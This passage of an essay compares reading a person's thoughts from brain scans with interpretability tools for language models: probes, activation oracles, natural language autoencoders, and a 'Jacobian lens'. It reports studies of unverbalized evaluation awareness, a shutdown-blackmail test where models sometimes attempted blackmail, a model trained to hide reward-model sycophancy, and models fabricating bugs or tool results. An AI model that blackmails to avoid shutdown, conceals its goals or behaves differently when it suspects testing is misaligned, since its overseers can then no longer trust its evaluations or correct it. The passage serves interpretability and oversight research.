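If researchers know which brain activity is the thought, they can use recordings to see directly that it occurred in Ana's brain and roughly where. That shows the thought was not the experimenter's, but it does not show whether the thought was Ana's or only her visual system's.

To establish the pattern's role, researchers would have to intervene, for example by suppressing it on some occasions and checking whether Ana became less likely to plan a call, mention her brother or keep the evening free. The range of effects matters, because a pattern that only made her recognize his name faster would be more like the edge calculation than like a thought of hers. In the neurofeedback experiments, an induced pattern changed people's reactions to an animal, but there was no sign that they could use the pattern in reasoning.

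Suppressing the pattern would be a better test than producing it. If researchers produced the pattern by stimulating Ana's brain, they might learn what it can do, but the thought would have come from them, not from her beliefs. To find out whether the original thought was hers, they would have to trace it back to her stored belief that she owes her brother a call. For example, they could check whether the pattern became rarer after she learned that her sister had already arranged for him to visit. If it did, that would suggest that the pattern depended on what she believed.

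To test for awareness, researchers would need a brain measure calibrated against people's reports, with all the problems that involves. They would also have to assume that it works for experiences the speaking person cannot report. In a split-brain patient, even a perfect measure might show that an experience occurred without showing whose it was.

Brain evidence is least useful for showing whether a person endorses a thought. A scan might predict that Ana would agree that she should call her brother, but the experimenter could learn this more reliably by asking her. She would answer by considering her brother and what she owes him, and until she does, there may be no judgment for a scan to detect. Researchers could at least test whether the brain pattern responds to her judgment. Pickard notes that people can sincerely judge that racism is wrong while their behavior reveals unconscious racist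 attitudes that the judgment does not change. If Ana carefully decided that she did not need to call, and the pattern continued unchanged, the thought would be outside her control. It could still be hers, as an obsessive thought is, but she would have good reason to say that she did not endorse it.

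## Reading what a language model represents but does not say

Researchers can record all the relevant activity in a language model, return it to the same moment many times, and change one pattern without disturbing the rest. Many of the experiments that would help with Ana are impossible in a living brain because they require all three.

### Recording activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of numbers long. The lists pass through dozens of layers, and each layer updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Researchers copy it from the computer's memory while the model runs.

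Unlike an fMRI scan, a copied activation contains every value the model has at that point. Researchers can also run the model again on the same text, or on a version with one detail changed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 explain the same code 30 times. The code included a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the misleading names had largely caused it.

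A repeated run gives identical activations only if the computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way, and tiny numerical differences can change a model's answer. Researchers can also overwrite an activation or add a chosen list of numbers to it, a technique called steering, but they have no key to what the numbers represent.

### Probes and activation oracles

The simplest tool is a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, much as the earlier classifier was trained on brain scans to tell faces from houses. Every training example needs a label. To detect whether a model represents that it is being tested, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as ordinary use and the other as an evaluation. These labels record how the researchers framed the task, which may differ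 from how the model represented it. If the evaluation prompts were also more formal, the probe might detect formality instead.

Such probes can fail on new material. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would later output a particular marker. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Probes based on contrasts between prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

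An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activations into the oracle's input next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions that the other model had received
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
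- requests to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation came from

The known instructions and texts supplied all the answers, so nobody had to know what the model represented. The researchers then tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word was not in the input, so the oracle could not have found it merely by recovering the input text.

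Oracles also produce answers without evidence for them, as the face-or-house classifier did. According to *current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle had an AUC of only 0.55 when predicting which of two answers a model was about to give. It produced made-up numbers when asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems.

### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that requires neither labels nor a question. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English, then tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of one language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged. The other two become the verbalizer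 and the reconstructor. Training works like this:

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers copy an activation, h, from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without access to h, and outputs its own list of numbers, AR(z).
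4. The program measures how far AR(z) is from h. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

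FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

The fraction of variance explained is 0 for a program that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the average was (5, 5). If an activation is (8, 3) and its reconstruction is (7, 4.5), the squared error is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. Outputting the average would give a squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. Since 3.25 is a quarter of 13, the reconstruction explains 0.75 of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

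An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries of texts, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after being told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text breaks off. In some early runs without these summaries, the verbalizer's text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Later in training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries. Nobody labels the activations, but the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about what another is "thinking about".

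### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reconstructor needs only enough information to locate the activation, just as a courier can find "the house with the red door, where the dentist lives" even if a baker lives there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that says a state occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing without affecting the score.

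The verbalizer sometimes makes things up, which researchers call confabulation. In one case it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. In another, it named a particular source that a text about Korean historical records never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no record against which to check claims about what the model was doing with it.

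*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor of a publicly released autoencoder turned several descriptions into activations, and Denamganaï checked which came closest to the original activation. The conversation's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions with a single claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it won only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which may be no better than guessing. The test may be slightly too harsh, because it assumes that the autoencoder's own description is true. If the claim was already false before it was changed, there is no reason to expect the unchanged description to win.

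Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed individual claims in the verbalizer's text to see whether the reconstruction got worse. In a released autoencoder for a smaller model, it got worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But even if the reversal test misses as much as that check did, the share would be only about 7 percent. Dingeto also found that the activations contained much less about specific facts than about the general topic. The verbalizer was adding details, as the language model in Ana's decoder might.

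The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose content was fully known. Such codes do not seem to explain the results from the released autoencoders. Reconstruction barely changed when Denamganaï reworded the descriptions or when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated them into French.

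### Suspicions of being tested

Companies test models in invented situations before releasing them. A model may register that a situation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can easily detect this awareness when the model writes that it suspects a test. The awareness is unverbalized if only the model's activations show signs of it.

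In one test, Anthropic checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it is told that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of unverbalized awareness in 16 percent of runs on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in real conversations on Claude's website.

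These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model detected awareness in any of them. If the grader wrongly detected awareness in one description in 200, it would flag 22 percent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of transcripts with no awareness. The low percentage for real conversations shows that errors were much rarer than that in those transcripts, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test.

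The grader also counted a rather broad range of descriptions as awareness. It accepted a description of the text as merely "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a well-known kind of exam question without representing that anyone is examining it, since users paste exam questions into chatbots too. It is often unclear whether the model holds the content of the verbalizer's text as a judgment about its situation.

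### Testing a reading without knowing the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's beliefs are unobservable, so they cannot mark each reading right or wrong. Instead, they make a suspicion of testing more or less likely and see whether the readings follow. They did this in three ways:

- They compared transcripts of evaluations with transcripts of real use. Signs of awareness were more common in the evaluations. They appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
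- They steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt saying that it was undergoing testing and for a similar prompt that did not. In six evaluations, adding this difference increased the signs of awareness and subtracting it reduced them.
- They made the prompts more realistic. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of awareness stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences could be chance.

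Šekrst and Geld object that the readings would change in the same way if the model were tracking only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark. This is a good objection to the comparison with real use and to the rewritten prompts, because both changed the wording along with the likelihood of a test. Steering did not change the prompts, but the numbers it added came from a prompt that mentioned testing, so a verbalizer that responded only to the topic of tests would also pass. A better experiment would keep a benchmark question word for word and change only the information the model is given about who is asking it and why.

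The method is useful only for comparisons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

Researchers have one advantage when they study language models rather than people. Unlike a decoder trained on Ana's reports, natural language autoencoders do not learn from the model's reports about itself, so a reading that disagrees with what the model writes is not automatically an error.

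But thermoscopes first had to agree with people's sensations, and the autoencoder did poorly on the closest equivalent check. In the blackmail test, Claude often wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. However, the autoencoder's descriptions showed no awareness of a test even at tokens right next to the written suspicion. If the method can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that there was none.

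Psychologists can sometimes get around the lack of an independent standard by recording what a person did. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Many people did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. A transcript similarly records what a model read and wrote, but not how it represented its situation.

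### Editing a description to change what the model does

Researchers scrambled a signal in Dennett's locust to see whether the animal needed it. They can intervene more precisely in a language model by changing a state so that it matches a different description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break:

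h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text instead of adding the difference. This weakens the evidence that the text had captured the whole plan.

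The added numbers might also have made the word "mouse" more likely whether or not there was a plan. Another experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number. Adding random numbers instead had less effect.

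Šekrst and Geld accept that the state helped cause the answer but point out that it might be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief. Steering would then work much like telling Claude that even numbers are penalized. The result is also sensitive to details of the prompt and numerical details of the calculation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

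### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can check the readings by training a model to have a secret that they know. In one auditing game, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it had learned that reward models favor, and to hide this. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training made Haiku behave oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to discover the one motive behind all of these behaviors. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model.

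This is an advantage, though the agents still usually failed. It is also unclear where the information in the successful descriptions came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the model with the secret, so it had the same hidden knowledge and might have supplied some of it without finding it in the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks for this kind of problem in a different method by scoring a fixed set of candidate concepts, swapping in another activation, and testing whether the ranking changes to match.

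Secrets that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to find, because the model can be compared with the original. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a word. For most of their test models, the verbalizer could name the word from the difference. Researchers studying ordinary behavior usually have no earlier version of the model that differs only in what they want to explain.

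In the study that included the misnamed inputs, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behavior. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The researchers knew the answers because they had made the changes and rerun the model. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and a third tool did not improve the agent's predictions. The autoencoder's text often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had affected the behavior. The cause of ordinary behavior is often one of many things in the prompt, so it stands out less than a planted secret, which is absent from the prompt.

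This makes Anthropic's success stories less impressive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to find training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior, and the models' first three guesses often included this cause. The readings still had some value because they gave the researchers a reason to investigate that cause.

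### Better readings

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed tests for information that a model has but does not report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays and asked for the writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. In other tests, they gave Qwen a broken tool, and it made up the result without saying so. Some descriptions of the made-up passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest passages gave false alarms about 1 percent of the time.

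Bazzani and Mossing also improved the autoencoder by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions. The choice of layer had also mattered in the auditing game, where descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models. Rewarding true claims throughout training mostly made the descriptions vague, because vague claims are rarely false, but rewarding them only for a short period at the end made the descriptions more accurate.

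Scores on all the tests rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen solved math problems and in which period a book was written. We would expect this if some of the information an investigator wants contributes little to rebuilding an activation.

Dingeto's solution is to train the target model itself so that a simple probe can always read certain chosen information from its activations. In one test, a program rewrote descriptions so that they contained a lie but still got a high reconstruction score. A probe on the specially trained model detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on an ordinary model. The equivalent for Ana would be to train her brain to keep her thoughts about her brother readable. Researchers must also decide in advance what they want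 to read, so the method would not reveal a thought that nobody had anticipated.

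## Whether such readings show what the model itself thinks

Some of the steps from a scan to Ana's thought are much easier with a language model, because researchers can copy its activations exactly and add known patterns to them. Showing what the model does with the content of those activations is no easier, and nobody knows whether any of a model's states are felt. It is harder to decide whose thought it is, because a language model has no obvious counterpart to Ana.

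### From active concepts to attitudes

The warning that *kill* and *humans* could belong to either an order or a prohibition applies to most tools for reading activations. The sparse autoencoder, one of the best known, breaks an activation into a few features from a very long list. Chalmers describes one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time. One feature responded mainly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. A running list of active features would be roughly a log of concepts, but an entry such as "kill, humans" would not show what the model was representing about killing humans.

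Chalmers also reports an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover the whole proposition that Greg lives in Italy from a model's activations, though it came from a small artificial world. The probes don't show the model's attitude to the proposition, which a model could represent as a fact, as a guess, or as a lie that a character is telling.

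Chalmers's proposed thought log would include a system's attitudes and, ideally, the reasons for them. He suggests recording only active or important attitudes, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and no log could list all of these. He would also allow "generalized" attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind. A thermostat may have no beliefs or desires, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. A log could therefore correctly list "Goal: I win this game of chess" for a system that has no thoughts. Such a log may be enough to predict what the system will do, but it does not settle whether the system has thoughts in the sense that Ana does.

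### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It looks for patterns in Claude's activations that make Claude more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

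J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final activation at that token or a later one, and E is the average over many tokens in a thousand texts. They multiply an activation by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. On average, each unit of the first adds 3 to the score of "spider" and 1 to the score of "ant", while each unit of the second adds nothing to "spider" and 2 to "ant". For the activation (2, 1), "spider" scores 6 and "ant" scores 4, so "spider" comes first. Because these effects are averaged across texts, a pattern that leads to "spider" in only one unusual text will hardly affect the result.

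Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activation that a few of these word patterns can capture. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Many of these patterns overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any one point.

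In several experiments, the researchers swapped one word pattern for another and left the rest of the activation alone:

- They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".
- They asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.
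- They replaced "France" with "China" in several questions, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts.

Researchers also told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange", although Claude wrote only the sentence.

The "soccer" result follows partly from the method, which selects patterns for their influence on what Claude says. The "spider" result is more surprising, because nobody selected the patterns for their use in reasoning. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that Claude used the animal to work out the number, and not that the "spider" pattern simply contains some of the pattern for "8".

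In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, describes trying to repeat the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation experiments succeeded, but those on rhyme and arithmetic failed. In questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suspects that the model was too weak or the questions too easy, but he still considers the central claims replicated. The evidence that these patterns carry intermediate steps of reasoning is therefore strongest for Claude.

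### States that guide the model without being available

When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines in about the right places, so it must keep track of how many characters it has written. The lens shows no numbers while Claude does this. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers do appear, and Claude gives an answer, such as 46. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, Claude's answer changed to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where it broke lines.

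So a language model has something like Block's distinction between accessible and inaccessible states. The character count resembles what Stich calls subdoxastic states, since it guides one kind of behavior but is not available for anything else until a question requires it. Even a perfectly accurate reading of that count would be a poor reason to say Claude was thinking about the number 46. The same problem can affect natural language autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct the whole activation and may therefore describe states of either kind.

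Even a word in the lens may play no part in the task. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had been in the lens during that task too.

The lens can also miss accessible states, because it covers only concepts named by a single token. And its output has no grammar, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts are related. The problem with "kill, humans" therefore remains.

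### Whether "fake" was a judgment

In the test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer or executive, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. A natural reading is that Claude had judged the situation to be staged. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling a representation in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

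Accuracy means the representation is generally right about things the model is in a position to get right. The emails were fake, but one correct case is weak evidence, and researchers would also have to check that the pattern is absent when the emails are real. Coherence means the model's representations fit together logically. The lens also listed "threat", "survival" and "shutdown", which could reflect either genuine alarm or the model following the plot of a story.

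The reading looks weakest on uniformity, which means that the representation works in the same way across different topics. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read forged search results, and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to put an invented bug into a program and present it as a discovery. The lens gives the same word in both cases, although it seems to be a judgment about what the model was reading in the first and may be part of a plan in the second.

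There is better evidence that the model uses these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. Claude then mentioned that it might be in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. But Nanda points out that removing these patterns may mainly stop the model from writing the words. What a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so writing down the suspicion might have kept Claude from attempting blackmail. If so, the experiment shows little about whether an unwritten suspicion would have had the same effect.

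### Why access is not feeling

The researchers modeled their experiments on global workspace theory. It holds that the brain has many specialized systems that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, responded to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They accept that information in the J-space is globally available and see early signs that Claude monitors its own states.

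Dehaene and Naccache also list what Claude lacks compared with the brain. In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace through a sudden all-or-nothing change that they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues later found something similar in Claude when they fed it a blend of two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other. But the brain sustains conscious content by passing signals around in loops, whereas Claude's layers run once for each token. Claude also has no body, conversations do not change its long-term connections, and it probably has no sense of continuing over time.

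For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, and they expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear as science explains the processing. Someone who agrees will think the J-space is evidence of consciousness in the full sense. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are much less sure. They accept that Claude has a set of representations with special availability, but consider it unproven that these form a unified stream, because each might have become available through its own mechanism.

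Even a complete workspace might not produce experience. As Butlin and colleagues explain, scientists developed the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons can't reveal whether experience also requires something both kinds of state share, such as a living brain. If it does, Claude could have the workspace and feel nothing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that the experiments do not show that Claude has experiences, and that probably no experiment could settle whether it does.

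Claude's descriptions of its own experience do little to settle whether these readings show what it thinks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space patterns while Claude described its stream of consciousness, its language became flat and mechanical. The same happened when Claude described how someone else felt on opening an unexpected letter. The patterns apparently support writing about experience in general, so the change is not evidence that Claude had been reporting its own feelings.

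### Detecting an injected concept

Nobody can check Ana's report against a thought they know she had, but researchers can add a known pattern to a language model's activations and test whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject a "thought", then added the difference to its activations. Claude sometimes reported an injection and said it concerned capital letters. It reported the injection before writing anything about capitals, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

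*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later tested how often a model detected each of 500 concepts, with 100 trials per concept. The average detection rate was 38 percent, with no false alarms. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63. It did well with vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, but missed abstract ones such as irony and ordinary ones such as pillows.

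Noticing an injection is easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often detected that something had been injected but named the wrong concept. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama gave none in 50, though 30 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. A model that detects an injection and guesses what it was has some access to its own state, but much less than a person who knows what she is thinking.

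Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, that are especially good at copying J-space patterns. When they switched off this group, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the injected state. But the researchers created that state themselves, as if they had stimulated Ana's brain, and models may be worse at detecting the weaker states that arise in ordinary use.

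### Who the thinker would be

People use the name "Claude" for a trained network, for the character the network plays, and for whatever is answering them in a particular conversation. Butlin and colleagues add that, if there is any experience, each run through the network's layers might have its own.

The network is the natural choice for the thinker if a thought belongs to whatever it occurs in. But the same network can serve many conversations at once, and a state in one of them is not available in the others. John Campbell's idea is that a person's thoughts depend on her standing beliefs and can also change them. The network fits only the first half of this, because what it learned in training shapes the state, but the state does not change the network.

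Most of what a thought does takes longer than a single pass through the model's layers. During a conversation, the attention mechanism can retrieve what the model represented at earlier tokens, so a state can affect an answer several sentences later. If we identify thoughts by their role, the conversation is therefore the best candidate for what does the thinking. It could have something like a passing thought, although the thought would not outlast the exchange.

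Some evidence also suggests that the readings show what the assistant character thinks. Language models first learn to predict text of all kinds, and later training teaches them to answer as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after this later training on a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and reported that the pain was gone. Before the training, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" as the model read the message. Afterwards, it showed "dangerous" and "WARNING", which are what the assistant, rather than the user, would think about the dose.

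In another experiment, the researchers made Claude begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejects. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, although Claude went on to argue for the option in 88 percent of cases. When they made it begin with a factual mistake instead, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped. They interpret "BUT" as an objection that Claude does not voice. If they are right, the objection would be the character's own in roughly the way that Ana's thought would be hers, because it arises from the character's standing preferences.

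Some of what the lens shows, though, is about someone other than the assistant. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same patterns represented an emotion whether the text attributed it to the user, to someone in a story or to the assistant. If the lens shows "panic", the model may be panicking in some functional sense, or it may be representing a frightened person in the text. Ana's decoder could produce a similar error if she were remembering her mother saying "I should call my brother", but the risk is constant with a language model because so much of its work is representing what other people say and think.

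### What a model's denial is worth

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anything had been injected, but its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs weakened in the last few layers, just before the model produced its answer. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

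These figures show that the model's default denial was almost no evidence against an injection. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and that the model gives no false alarms without the document. Without the document, it denies 99.7 percent of injections, so its "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 49.9 percent. The model would say no almost regardless of what was there, so Kozuch's argument about human denials applies here too, with measured numbers. With the document, a "no" lowers the probability to 38 percent, and a "yes" raises it to more than 98 percent.

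Even when the model detects an injection, it often can't identify which concept was injected. With nine concepts to choose from, a perfect report would carry about 3.2 bits of information. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it.

Ana's "no" counts as evidence partly because she has no reason to say it unless she believes it. Training shapes a language model's answers about itself, so it may deny a state because it learned that this is what an assistant says. Some models have learned to hide things deliberately. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained to please reward models and conceal this had "reward" and "bias" in its J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. If that model denied trying to please reward models, the denial would be no evidence that it wasn't trying to.

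Training a model's reports can also change the states they describe. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They tested it on summaries of work in which an agent had fabricated a bug, without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in its J-space. When they removed the new patterns, the score rose to 0.22. So a report learned in training can still be accurate, because the training may also have produced the state it describes.

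The most reasonable way to assess a model's denial is to measure how often the same model, given the same instructions, reports states that researchers know are present. If it usually does, the denial deserves some weight. This test works for concepts, which researchers can inject into the model. They cannot knowingly inject a feeling, so they have no comparable way to test a model's claims that it feels something or feels nothing.
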